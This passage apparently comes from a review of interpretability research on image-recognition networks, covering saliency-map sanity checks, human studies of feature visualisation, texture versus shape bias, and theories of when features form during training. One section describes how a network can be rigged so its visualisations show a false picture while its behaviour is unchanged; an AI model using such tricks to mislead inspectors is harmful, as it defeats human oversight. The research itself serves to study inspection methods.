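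The backward pass multiplies each active filter by the signal that reaches its unit from above, then adds up the results. In a random network that signal is negative as often as positive. Ordinary backpropagation keeps both signs, so the sum is noise, but when guided backpropagation drops the negative signals, the sum is close to the patch. Doing this everywhere in the image restores the whole photograph, and the result is almost the same whichever category's score the calculation started from.

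This works with a realistic number of units when the filters are small. About a thousand filters of three by three pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. When Nie and colleagues tried a network in which every hidden unit received the entire image, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 filters in a convolutional network.

The deconvnet does not use information about which units were off, and in a random network without pooling it produced only noise. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer, it produced a recognisable cat, because the positions it records during pooling carry information about the photograph.

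Training does change these pictures. In a trained VGG16, the lower layers discard patches that don't activate their filters, such as smooth background, so the picture shows the animal more cleanly. But these layers discard nearly the same patches whichever category is being examined. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet pictures stayed almost the same.

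The result from Nie and colleagues weakens the 2013 deconvnet projections as evidence. A projection that contains a beak may show only that the photograph had a beak inside the unit's receptive field. But Nie and colleagues studied category scores, not single units in the middle layers, so their result doesn't settle how much can be learned about one unit from its projection. Zeiler and Fergus also had evidence that did not depend on the deconvnet, because the units' activity fell when they covered the regions shown in the projections with a grey square.

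Even a saliency map made from the plain gradient can show edges when the network has learned nothing, so crisp outlines in a map are not evidence that a network has learned edge detectors. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with one random three-by-three-pixel filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The filter covers each pixel at nine positions, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a flat region the ReLU is active at all nine positions or at none, so the gradient is the same throughout the region. Near an edge the ReLU is active at only some of them, so the gradient changes and the edge appears in the map.

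*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images and the task. An ordinary photograph of a bird has one prominent object, so a trained and an untrained network may highlight the same region for different reasons. The study used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the right object for each trained network, and its maps for a random network looked different. The method did as well as the plain gradient on this version of the test.

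Researchers still use the original version of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, found that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably. A map that passes the test depends on the learned weights, but it could still mark a bird's head when the network relies on the eye.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Another test of a picture is whether it helps someone predict a unit's activation on a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using synthetic images made with the method of Olah's group.

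In each trial, a participant studied nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study pictures were synthetic in some trials and real photographs in others. The researchers had intended the real photographs only as a baseline.

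| Study pictures | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, 23 new participants | 72% | 91% |
| One strong picture only | about 65% | 73% |

Synthetic images clearly helped, since participants were close to guessing without any study pictures. But photographs helped more, and correct answers also came almost four seconds faster with them. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. The units that Olah's group had chosen as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so bad examples were not the reason synthetic images did worse than photographs.

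The photographs had an advantage because the test pictures were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that these methods are meant to explain how networks respond to real images, which seems right for a network that recognises birds.

The high scores are weaker evidence that people understood exactly what the units detect. For a unit that responds to beaks, the strong test picture would probably be a bird and the weak one might be a truck. A participant who thought the unit detected feathers, or birds in general, would still choose correctly.

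Olah's group had recommended synthetic images as a way to separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. Someone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict what happens when that cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task to test this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more.

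Five groups of 50 people took the test online. The group given no study pictures was right 60% of the time, probably because guessing that the main object matters often works. The other four groups were right about 67% of the time, whether they studied synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything but the most important patch blurred. The pictures gave a small but real benefit, and synthetic images did not show their supposed advantage over the others. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and found no clear advantage for synthetic images either.

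A square 90 pixels wide would often cover a bird's whole head, so even a perfect score would not show that people could tell a beak detector from an eye detector.

### Larger networks and harder photographs

These results concerned one network from 2014. A larger network might have units that are easier to understand, for instance because it has enough units to give each feature its own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine networks with the task from 2020. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, and the largest was a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two had learned from 400 million pictures instead of ImageNet's million or so. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

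With photographs to study, people scored around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. Scores were no higher for any other network than for GoogLeNet, and were slightly lower for ConvNeXt and for the vision transformers, a newer design without convolutional layers. Neither more training data nor higher accuracy made the units easier to predict. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network, even one trained to resist imperceptible changes to its input, although that training did make the synthetic images more useful.

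The 80% average comes from tests with photographs at the very ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two networks with less extreme photographs. In the easiest of these versions, the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about 1% of all photographs activated the unit more. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance.

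In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, 13,000 would rank above the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, but people usually look at only the top nine. Zimmermann and colleagues found no separate cluster of activations at the top of the range, and argued that a unit should therefore respond to the same thing in the top few photographs as in the other high-ranking ones. A smooth distribution doesn't guarantee that, because a unit could respond most strongly to beaks and slightly less strongly to thorns, with no gap between the two.

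These tests also treat each unit separately. If a feature is spread over several units, people may predict each unit's responses poorly even though the feature is easy to describe.

### A unit with a false picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its synthetic images show almost anything. In one example, they used InceptionV1's output units for feathers and doughnuts to build a new unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when visualised.

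The trick needs a detector *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Call the activations of the feather and doughnut units *F* and *D*, and let *k* be a large number. The new wiring amounts to

*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*,

where *A* is the activation of the new unit. Take *k* = 100 and a photograph of a feather with *F* = 8 and *D* = 1. Because *E* is 1, *B* is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and *C* is 8, so *A* is 8, the same as the feather unit. Activation maximisation starts from noise, for which *E* is 0. Now *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. Every step of the search therefore makes the image more like a doughnut, and the feather unit has no influence on it.

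The detector can easily distinguish the images in the search from photographs because the two look nothing alike, from the first noise to the finished picture. It was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every output unit such a circuit, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the pictures showed the *Mona Lisa*.

A second method, which needs no detector, works because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added extra units to a middle layer of a ResNet-50, with biases so negative that no photograph in the training set could turn them on. Only the search for a synthetic image reaches activations high enough to turn them on, and from then on the extra units determine what the image looks like. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly the same picture,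 and the network's accuracy did not change.

An inspector who relies on a company's network to produce trustworthy pictures needs to worry about sabotage, but few researchers do. The demonstration also raises the question of whether photographs and synthetic images activate the same units between input and output in ordinary networks.

To find out, Geirhos and colleagues visualised the output units of an unaltered InceptionV1. They recorded the activations in each layer and computed

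similarity = (*r*(picture, same) − *r*(different)) / (*r*(same) − *r*(different)).

Here *r*(picture, same) is the average correlation between a synthetic image for a category, such as "cat", and photographs of that category. The other two terms are the average correlation between photographs of the same category and the average correlation between photographs of different categories. A value of 1 means the synthetic cat resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more closely than photographs of aeroplanes do.

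The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic cat can have odd colours and no background. The low values in the middle layers are more troubling, because Olah's group reported part detectors there. If the network recognises cat photographs through units for ears and paws, it seems to recognise the synthetic cat largely through other units. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

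That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports, because the experiment covered only output units, whose synthetic images have to pass through the whole network. A curve unit in the fifth layer is much closer to the input, and both drawn and photographed curves activate it. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust a picture of a whole category, but a weaker reason to distrust a picture of a curve.

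### What the highest point of a function reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a synthetic image is guaranteed to show how a unit responds to other images. Suppose the search works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, say 10 and 0. Someone who knows nothing more can guess 5 for any new image and be wrong by at most 5. Their theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

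The proof constructs a second function with the same highest and lowest points but different values elsewhere. For example, two units might both reach 10 for the same perfect beak and 0 for the same grey square, while one responds to thorns at 9 and the other at 1. Their synthetic images would be identical, so the images wouldn't be enough to determine even whether a unit's response to a thorn is closer to the top or the bottom of its range.

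Extra knowledge about the unit helps only if it is very strong. A guarantee is possible if the unit's activation is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. Knowing that the activation changes only slowly between similar images helps with the cruder question of top or bottom. Knowing only that the activation function is convex, or made of flat pieces as in a ReLU network, does not help. The same reasoning applies to a unit's top nine photographs, because two units can share those and differ on all the others.

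A theorem about guarantees covers the worst possible function, while training produces particular ones. People who studied synthetic images were right well over half the time, so the images do carry information about real units. The theorem means that this information cannot come from the picture alone but also depends on how trained networks usually behave, which researchers must establish by other means.

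Many researchers who use these pictures would accept this. Olah's group wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and their case for curve detectors used six other kinds of evidence, including tests with drawn curves and hand-written weights. On this view, researchers use a picture to form a hypothesis ("this unit detects curves to the upper left") and other experiments to test it. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm.

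This is a good defence of the curve work, but not of the many labels based only on pictures, such as "bird beaks" for unit 479. Pictures also influence which hypotheses people think to test. Someone who sees a beak in a synthetic image will probably test beaks, and may never try the leaf that activates the unit just as strongly.

### Texture or shape

If unit 479 does respond to photographs of beaks and to few others, it might be responding to the pointed outline, as in Hinton's sketch, or to the smooth, hornlike surface. Similarly, the whole network could recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur.

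Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set the two against each other. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make cue-conflict images. The best-known has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to choose among 16 categories, including birds, and the researchers computed

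shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

leaving out answers that matched neither. People chose the shape about 96% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it about 22% of the time. When the researchers trained the same design on repainted photographs, whose textures no longer indicated the category, its shape bias rose to about 81%. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary photographs give them little reason to.

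Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks, called BagNets, that cannot use the overall shape of an object. A BagNet computes category scores for each small patch of an image separately, then averages them over all the patches. Swapping two patches doesn't change the result, so the network cannot use the fact that a beak sits in front of an eye. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right category was among the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, better than AlexNet. ImageNet therefore doesn't require the kind of unit Hinton described for a bird's head, which depends on how the parts are arranged.

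Networks may still use shape. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels can contain an entire beak, with its outline, so a BagNet could have beak detectors that rely on shape alone.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected to tests that force a network to choose between conflicting cues, because the choice doesn't measure how much the network relies on each cue. Suppose a network can name 90% of objects from shape alone and 95% from texture alone. Given a cat with elephant skin, it might follow the texture nearly every time and get a shape bias close to 0, even though it would lose little accuracy without any texture at all. Repainting the cat may also destroy small shapes. Its outline survives, but elephant wrinkles run across its eyes and nose, so a network that relied on eyes would count as biased towards texture.

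Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much people and networks depended on each. Convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, though newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence considerably. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

The two results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the experiments measured different things. The 2019 experiment measured which cue a network follows when the overall outline and the surface disagree, and the 2025 experiment measured how much worse a network performs when a cue is missing. A network that recognises birds by beaks, eyes and feet, without checking how they fit together, could do badly on cue-conflict images and still depend on shape. That would fit the idea of part detectors quite well. But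 both studies tested only a network's answers, and a single unit inside it may depend on something else.

### A test for a beak detector

An experimenter can apply the same logic to one unit by varying the beak's outline, surface and surroundings independently. The experimenter could take photographs in which people have outlined the beaks and make eight versions of each. Each version would combine the original outline or a blunt shape of equal area, the original surface or a patch of bark, and the bird's head or a plain background. The table gives invented average activations for an imaginary unit.

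| Beak region | With the bird's head | On a plain background |
|---|---|---|
| Beak outline, beak surface | 10 | 8 |
| Beak outline, bark surface | 7 | 5 |
| Blunt outline, beak surface | 3 | 1 |
| Blunt outline, bark surface | 2 | 0 |

The effect of each property is the average activation with it minus the average without it. For the outline this is

(10 + 8 + 7 + 5)/4 − (3 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 6.

The same calculation gives 2 for the surface and 2 for the surroundings. This unit responds mainly to the outline of a beak, and less to its surface and surroundings. A unit that mostly detected birds' heads would have a large effect for the surroundings and a small one for the outline.

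The averages could mislead if a unit responds only to a combination of properties. A unit whose activation is 10 when a beak outline appears on a bird's head, and 0 otherwise, would have an effect of 5 for the outline and 5 for the surroundings. It would seem to respond moderately to each, although it responds only when both are present. The experimenter therefore has to look at all eight numbers as well as the averages.

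Cutting and pasting creates sharp borders, which a network full of edge detectors will respond to, so every version should go through the same cutting and blending, including the one that ends up looking like the original photograph. Making the same changes to a piece of wing would show whether the unit reacts to editing in general. Thorns, pencil tips and roof corners on plain backgrounds would show whether it responds to beaks in particular or to any pointed shape. The test should include photographs that activate the unit moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly.

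The experimenter should choose the unit using one set of photographs and test it on another, then repeat both steps in a copy of the network with random weights for comparison.

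## When features form during training, and why (2013 to 2026)

Comparing a trained network with its random start shows that training changed it, but not when its features formed or why it learned those features rather than others. To find out when, researchers save copies of a network during training and compare them. Theorists have done most of the work on why, using networks and data simple enough to analyze mathematically.

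### Lower layers settle first

Zeiler and Fergus's snapshots had suggested that lower layers settle before upper ones, but each relied on a single photograph per unit. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared whole layers instead. They ran the same images through a network at many moments in its training and measured how closely each layer's activations resembled those of the finished network. The comparison has four steps:

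1. Write down each unit as a list of its activations on all the images.
2. In each of the two layers, find the combinations of units that vary most from image to image. Keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variation, and drop the rest as noise.
3. Find the weighted sum in one layer and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly. Then find the next such pair, unrelated to the first, and so on.
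4. Average the correlations.

Because of the third step, the measure does not depend on how a layer divides its features among its units. For example, if one copy of a layer has a beak unit and a wheel unit, and another instead has two units that each mix beak and wheel equally, as in Bau's rotation experiment, the similarity of the two copies is 1.

Raghu and colleagues used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 to train a plain convolutional network and a residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers. In both networks, the layers nearest the pixels reached their final form first and the others followed roughly in order, except for the very top layers.

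Freeze Training uses this order to save computation. The lowest layer stops learning early and the others stop one after another. The fourth of ten layers, for example, would stop 40% of the way through training. Over ten runs, networks trained this way did slightly better on new pictures than networks trained normally, so the late changes in the lower layers were unnecessary, at least on CIFAR-10. But random filters also do quite well on CIFAR-10, so the result is only weak evidence that the frozen layers had finished learning good features.

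The measure can also overstate similarity in the first layer. A filter of three by three pixels in three colours has 27 weights. Before the ReLU, the sums from 27 independent random filters determine every pixel value in the patch, so weighted sums of them can reproduce any filter the layer later learns. Without the second step, such a layer would have a similarity of 1 before training began. Higher layers usually have many more inputs than units, so their random filters can't reproduce every possible filter in this way.

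Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallower layers tend to converge faster, defining convergence by how the weights approach a minimum of the error. They attributed the faster convergence to flatter minima. They argue that slopes near a flat minimum are more stable, so one step is a better guide to the next, even though the slopes are also smaller and produce smaller steps.

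They added that shallower layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function. "Frequency" here means how quickly the right answer changes as the input changes, not how broad or fine the stripes in a photograph are.

*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two possible explanations besides the smoother error. Shallow layers may end up closer to their starting weights, which would give them less far to go. Or their slopes may vanish as the error falls, leaving them without the signal that drives learning. If an edge layer stops for lack of a signal, every later layer must work with the edges it has by then, even if other edges would be better for building a beak detector.

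These measurements don't show when a beak unit appears, because they describe whole layers, not single units. Raghu's group found that in a fully connected layer of 512 units, the 25 best combinations of units gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, while even 100 well-chosen single units could not match the 20 best combinations. So a layer's space of features could settle early without any single unit coming to detect beaks.

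### A fin, a tail and 55,296 features

A small study comes closer to following one part detector as it forms. Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, were mainly interested in people. They taught volunteers to sort line drawings of fish into two invented species, the Kailfish and the Limfish, and measured how they perceived the fish before and after the training. The drawings differed in the tail, upper fin, side fin and mouth, each of which had two forms, and in clusters of dots unrelated to the species.

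They also trained a network on the easiest version of the task, where all four parts differed between the species. The network was an autoencoder with seven convolutional layers to compress the drawing, seven more to rebuild it, and another layer to name the species. They trained it first without labels, then with labels for 30 epochs. At intervals, they used activation maximisation, as Mordvintsev's group had, to draw what activated the units of the last layer.

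One unit, picked by eye, began with much the same picture as almost all the others. Over the 30 epochs, the picture narrowed to the upper fin and the lower end of the tail. Almost every unit in the layer came to respond to one or both of these parts. None responded most to the side fin or the mouth, although either would have identified the species just as well. That makes sense if training only lowers the error, because once the upper fin is enough to identify the species in every case, a mouth detector can't lower the error further. The volunteers who learned the task also reported using only one part each, but most often it was the side fin.

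Pérez-Gay and colleagues called the model a proof of concept and the network "toyish". They had little data and deliberately overfitted the network to it, partly because this gave better pictures. They warned that the small dataset and the overfitting both exaggerated how abruptly the network's representations of the two species separated once it received labels. The fish were also simple outlines with each part in a fixed place, so a unit could look like a fin detector while responding only to a few strokes at one spot. Such a unit would not work well on photographs of real fish.

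In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) followed features in a large network trained with CLIP, a method that trains one network on pictures and another on captions so that a picture and its own caption produce similar outputs. They added a ReLU after the final step and enlarged the output to 55,296 numbers, of which a typical picture activates fewer than 1%. This made individual outputs easier to interpret, and on average the sparse networks recognised objects about as well as an ordinary one trained the same way.

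One study examined the features at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. Recognisable concepts appeared early, but some outputs later came to stand for something completely different. A name that fits a unit halfway through training may therefore be wrong by the end.

However, "early" is relative to a long training run. The large networks saw 2.2 billion pairs of pictures and captions about six times, so 1% of training is roughly 130 million pairs. Zeiler and Fergus's network, whose upper layers took 40 epochs to develop, saw 91 million pictures in its whole training run (70 passes through 1.3 million photographs). The first look at the sparse network therefore came after more pictures than Zeiler and Fergus's network saw in all of its training. The features also belong to the final output of a vision transformer that learned from text, so a concept such as "beak" might come straight from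 the captions.

Both studies describe particular networks, whereas *Feature Lottery?* (2026) proposes a general theory of when concepts emerge. It also offers a way to detect, without labels, when such structure first becomes available during training. It points out that most researchers look for concepts only after training and assume that longer training gives better features. It argues that the features extracted with sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features) come from a "structured lottery" rather than gradual refinement.

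### Why strong patterns come first

The deep linear network is the best-understood model of when features form during training. It has hidden layers but no activation functions, so every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this network's learning exactly and showed that it learns the patterns in its data one after another, the strongest first.

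Suppose the network learns the properties of four animals: a robin, a parrot, a trout and a carp. Each animal has its own input, and each output stands for a property. Nine properties, such as beak, feathers and fins, separate the birds from the fish. Each is 0.5 for one pair and −0.5 for the other. A tenth property, a red breast, is 0.71 for the robin, −0.71 for the parrot and 0 for both fish.

These data contain two patterns. "Bird or fish" affects nine outputs, so its strength *s* is 3, the square root of 9. "Robin or parrot" affects one output and has a strength of 1. For larger data sets, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the patterns by splitting the table of correlations between inputs and outputs into pairs of input and output patterns, each pair with its own strength.

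For one pattern, let *w* be the weight from its inputs to the hidden layer and *v* the weight from there to its outputs. The network's own strength for the pattern is *a* = *w* × *v*, which training should bring to *s*. If the learning rate is small, gradient descent gives

*τ* d*w*/d*t* = *v*(*s* − *a*)

*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *w*(*s* − *a*),

where d/d*t* means the rate of change over time, and *τ* is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. Each weight grows in proportion to the other. If the two start out equal they remain equal, and the equations combine into

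*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

While *a* is tiny, so is its growth, because the right-hand side contains *a* itself. Growth speeds up as *a* rises and slows down again as *a* approaches *s*. The time to reach half strength from a start of *a*₀ is

*t* = (*τ*/2*s*) × ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀).

With a start of 0.001, the two patterns in the animal data have the following timetable.

| Share of full strength | "Bird or fish" (*s* = 3) | "Robin or parrot" (*s* = 1) |
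|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97*τ* | 2.35*τ* |
| 50% | 1.33*τ* | 3.45*τ* |
| 90% | 1.70*τ* | 4.55*τ* |

Both patterns grow from the start of training, but when the stronger one is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 0.014. The error stays flat for a long time, falls fairly suddenly, then levels off and falls again, so someone watching only the error might conclude that each feature had appeared suddenly.

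The hidden layer causes this order. In a network that connects inputs straight to outputs, the equation is *τ* d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, and every pattern reaches half strength at 0.69*τ*, regardless of its strength. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are patterns, the network learns only the strongest ones, so with a single hidden unit it would never learn to tell the robin from the parrot.

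The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with each other. To check how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues simulated networks that started from small random weights, using 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a family tree with five levels. The solution fitted the learning curves of the linear network reasonably well. It also fitted those of a network with tanh units, though they cautioned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

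### What a linear network leaves out

Photographs break the assumption about inputs, because they vary far more in some directions than in others. If the variance along a pattern is *p*, and *k* is the strength that the network should end up with, the equation becomes

*τ* d*a*/d*t* = 2*pa*(*k* − *a*),

so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as long. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Convergence Analysis of Over-parameterized Deep Linear Networks, and the Principal Components Bias*, analysed this effect to explain why convolutional networks of different designs seem to learn to classify images in the same order. They found that the same preference for high-variance directions also shapes the order in non-linear networks, mostly early in training. In photographs, those directions are broad areas of light and dark. A beak is small and its outline is fine detail, so on this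 account a network should learn beaks late, if it learns them at all.

A deep linear network can't learn to detect parts such as beaks. However many layers it has, its output is a weighted sum of the pixels, and no single set of weights gives a high value for a beak anywhere in the picture and a low one for everything else. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that adding hidden layers to a linear network changes how it learns but not what it can represent. The paper extends the analysis of linear networks to ReLU networks by treating them as assemblies of linear modules.

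The linear model also doesn't predict whether a single unit will detect a feature. Saxe's solution allows any rotation of the hidden layer, so the distinction "bird or fish" may be held by one unit or spread over all the units, with identical learning curves. Bau's group found that rotating a trained layer destroyed most of its detectors, so real networks tend to align features with single units in a way the linear model doesn't explain.

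### When hidden features barely change

Saxe's calculation used small starting weights, and large ones can change the outcome completely. In the earlier example of one path through the linear network, with weights *w* and *v*, we can subtract the starting output so that the network begins at 0 whatever its starting weights. Training then has to raise *w* × *v* by 3.

| Starting weights | Weights after training | Change in each |
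|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.73 and 1.73 | about 17 times as large |
| 10 and 10 | 10.15 and 10.15 | 1.5% |

Both networks fit the data perfectly. The second network's weights have hardly moved, because when *v* is 10, a small change in *w* has a large effect on the output. The order of learning also disappears, because the speed of learning depends on *w*² + *v*², which stays close to 200 throughout. Strong and weak patterns therefore reach half strength at the same time, as they do without a hidden layer.

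The second case is an example of the lazy regime, in which training succeeds while the hidden features stay close to their random start. The network then behaves almost exactly like a straight-line approximation to itself:

output ≈ starting output + Σ (change in weight × slope at the start).

The random starting weights fix the slopes, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes. In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough to change the slopes, so the approximation fails.

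The size of the starting weights and the way the network scales the sum of its hidden activations both affect which regime it trains in. Suppose the output is the sum of *n* activations, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by √*n*. To raise the output by 1, training can move every activation by a small amount *δ* in whichever direction helps. The output then rises by *nδ*/√*n* = √*n* × *δ*, so *δ* only has to be 1/√*n*. With 10,000 units that is 0.01, and no unit changes noticeably. Width alone does not make a network lazy, because if the network divides the sum by *n* instead, the output rises by only *δ*, and every activation has to move by 1 however many units there are.

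*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) argues that lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values, results from a choice of scale that researchers often make without noticing. The paper also reports that ordinary convolutional networks for image recognition became less accurate when forced to train this way. So lazy training does not normally explain the success of image networks. AlexNet's first layer is further evidence, since its filters changed visibly from noise to edges during training.

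A unit can learn to detect beaks only in the feature-learning regime. In a lazy network, each unit responds to almost the same things after training as before. If a unit detects beaks at the end, it did so by luck at the start, and a search of the untrained network would find it with nearly the same score. The network as a whole can still become sensitive to beaks, because thousands of tiny changes add up in the output, but no single unit accounts for that sensitivity.

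Feature learning is necessary for a learned detector but doesn't guarantee one. The hidden weights can move a long way and still end up as the blobs that Sanderson found in his digit network. The regimes are extremes, and one network may change a lot in some layers and little in others. Three groups of theorists have tried, in quite different ways, to answer the separate question of what a network in the feature-learning regime will learn.

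### Local filters from the statistics of images

Designers of convolutional networks choose to make the filters small. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, asked whether a network would learn small filters by itself if every hidden unit received the whole input.

They designed the inputs to share a few properties with images. Each starts as a smooth random signal *z*, in which nearby values are similar, and passes through an S-shaped curve *ψ*:

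*x* = *ψ*(*g* × *z*), rescaled to a standard size.

A small gain *g* keeps the signal smooth. If the gain is large, most values are pushed near the top or bottom of the curve, leaving flat stretches with sharp borders, somewhat like objects against a background. The network has to sort the signals into two categories, which differ in the distance over which values stay similar.

With a high gain, many hidden units each developed weights confined to one small region of the input, and together these regions covered it. The weights resembled the filters of a convolutional network that Ingrosso and Goldt trained on the same task. When they trained on bell-curve (Gaussian) signals with the same correlations between pairs of values, the hidden units learned wave-shaped weights spanning the whole input.

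The waves follow from symmetry. If a signal is equally likely to appear at any position, the correlation between two values depends only on the distance between them. The patterns that best describe such correlations are always waves, which is also why the principal components of photographs spread over the whole patch. A network needs information beyond pairwise correlations to form a feature confined to one place.

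That information lies in averages of products of three or more values. For a bell curve around 0, the average fourth power is always three times the square of the average square, so it adds no information beyond the average square. For a signal that takes only the values 1 and −1, both averages are 1, so the ratio is 1 instead of 3. Sharp borders also produce departures from the bell curve, and Ingrosso and Goldt showed in a simplified model how these departures turn a spread-out filter into a local one.

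This is a good explanation of why filters become local, and it agrees with Olshausen and Field, who also found that pairwise correlations were not enough. But the main evidence comes from artificial signals and networks with one hidden layer. The theory gives a reason to expect local, edge-like filters from photographs, but it doesn't explain how networks come to detect parts such as beaks.

### Features that the output is sensitive to

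Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) proposed a formula for the weights of a trained layer in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. Let *W* be the table of a layer's weights, with one row for each unit, and let ∇*f*(*x*) be the list of slopes of the network's output for each input to that layer. They proposed that after training

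*W*ᵀ*W* ∝ (1/*n*) Σₚ ∇*f*(*x*ₚ) ∇*f*(*x*ₚ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the *n* training examples and ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. It is a square table, and its entry for inputs *i* and *k* is the average of slope *i* times slope *k*. The corresponding entry on the left is the sum, over all the units, of the weight from *i* times the weight from *k*.

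Take three pixels, and suppose the output always rises with the first at a rate of 2, falls with the second at the same rate and ignores the third. The slopes are (2, −2, 0), and the average table is

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A layer with filters (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) gives 2, −2 and 0 in the same places, so it fits the formula. Its filters detect the contrast between the first two pixels, which the output depends on. In general, the formula implies that a layer strengthens the combinations of inputs that change the output most.

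Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether this is enough to learn features by building it into a method without backpropagation. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the label of a new picture from its similarity to each training picture. The measure of similarity is fixed, so a kernel machine on its own learns no features. They fitted the machine, computed the average table from its output, used the table to decide which differences between pictures should count most, and fitted it again. After several rounds, the machine performed very well on tabular data, and its features resembled those of neural networks.

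They also used photographs of faces labelled for attributes such as glasses. When displayed as an image, the strongest direction in the table highlighted the region of the face relevant to the attribute. A 2023 follow-up by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, *Mechanism of Feature Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the formula to the patches that a filter covers. The two sides of the formula were highly correlated in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks trained on ImageNet. This account has been tested on real photographs far more than the other two.

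However, some of the agreement follows from how backpropagation works. It finds the slopes for a layer's inputs by multiplying the slopes for the layer's units by *W*. So if *G* is the average table for the units, the right-hand side of the formula always equals *W*ᵀ*GW*, and the two sides agree whenever *G* is close to a multiple of the identity table (equal numbers on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere). The part that doesn't follow from the algebra is that training brings the network near this condition, so the correlation is less surprising than it looks.

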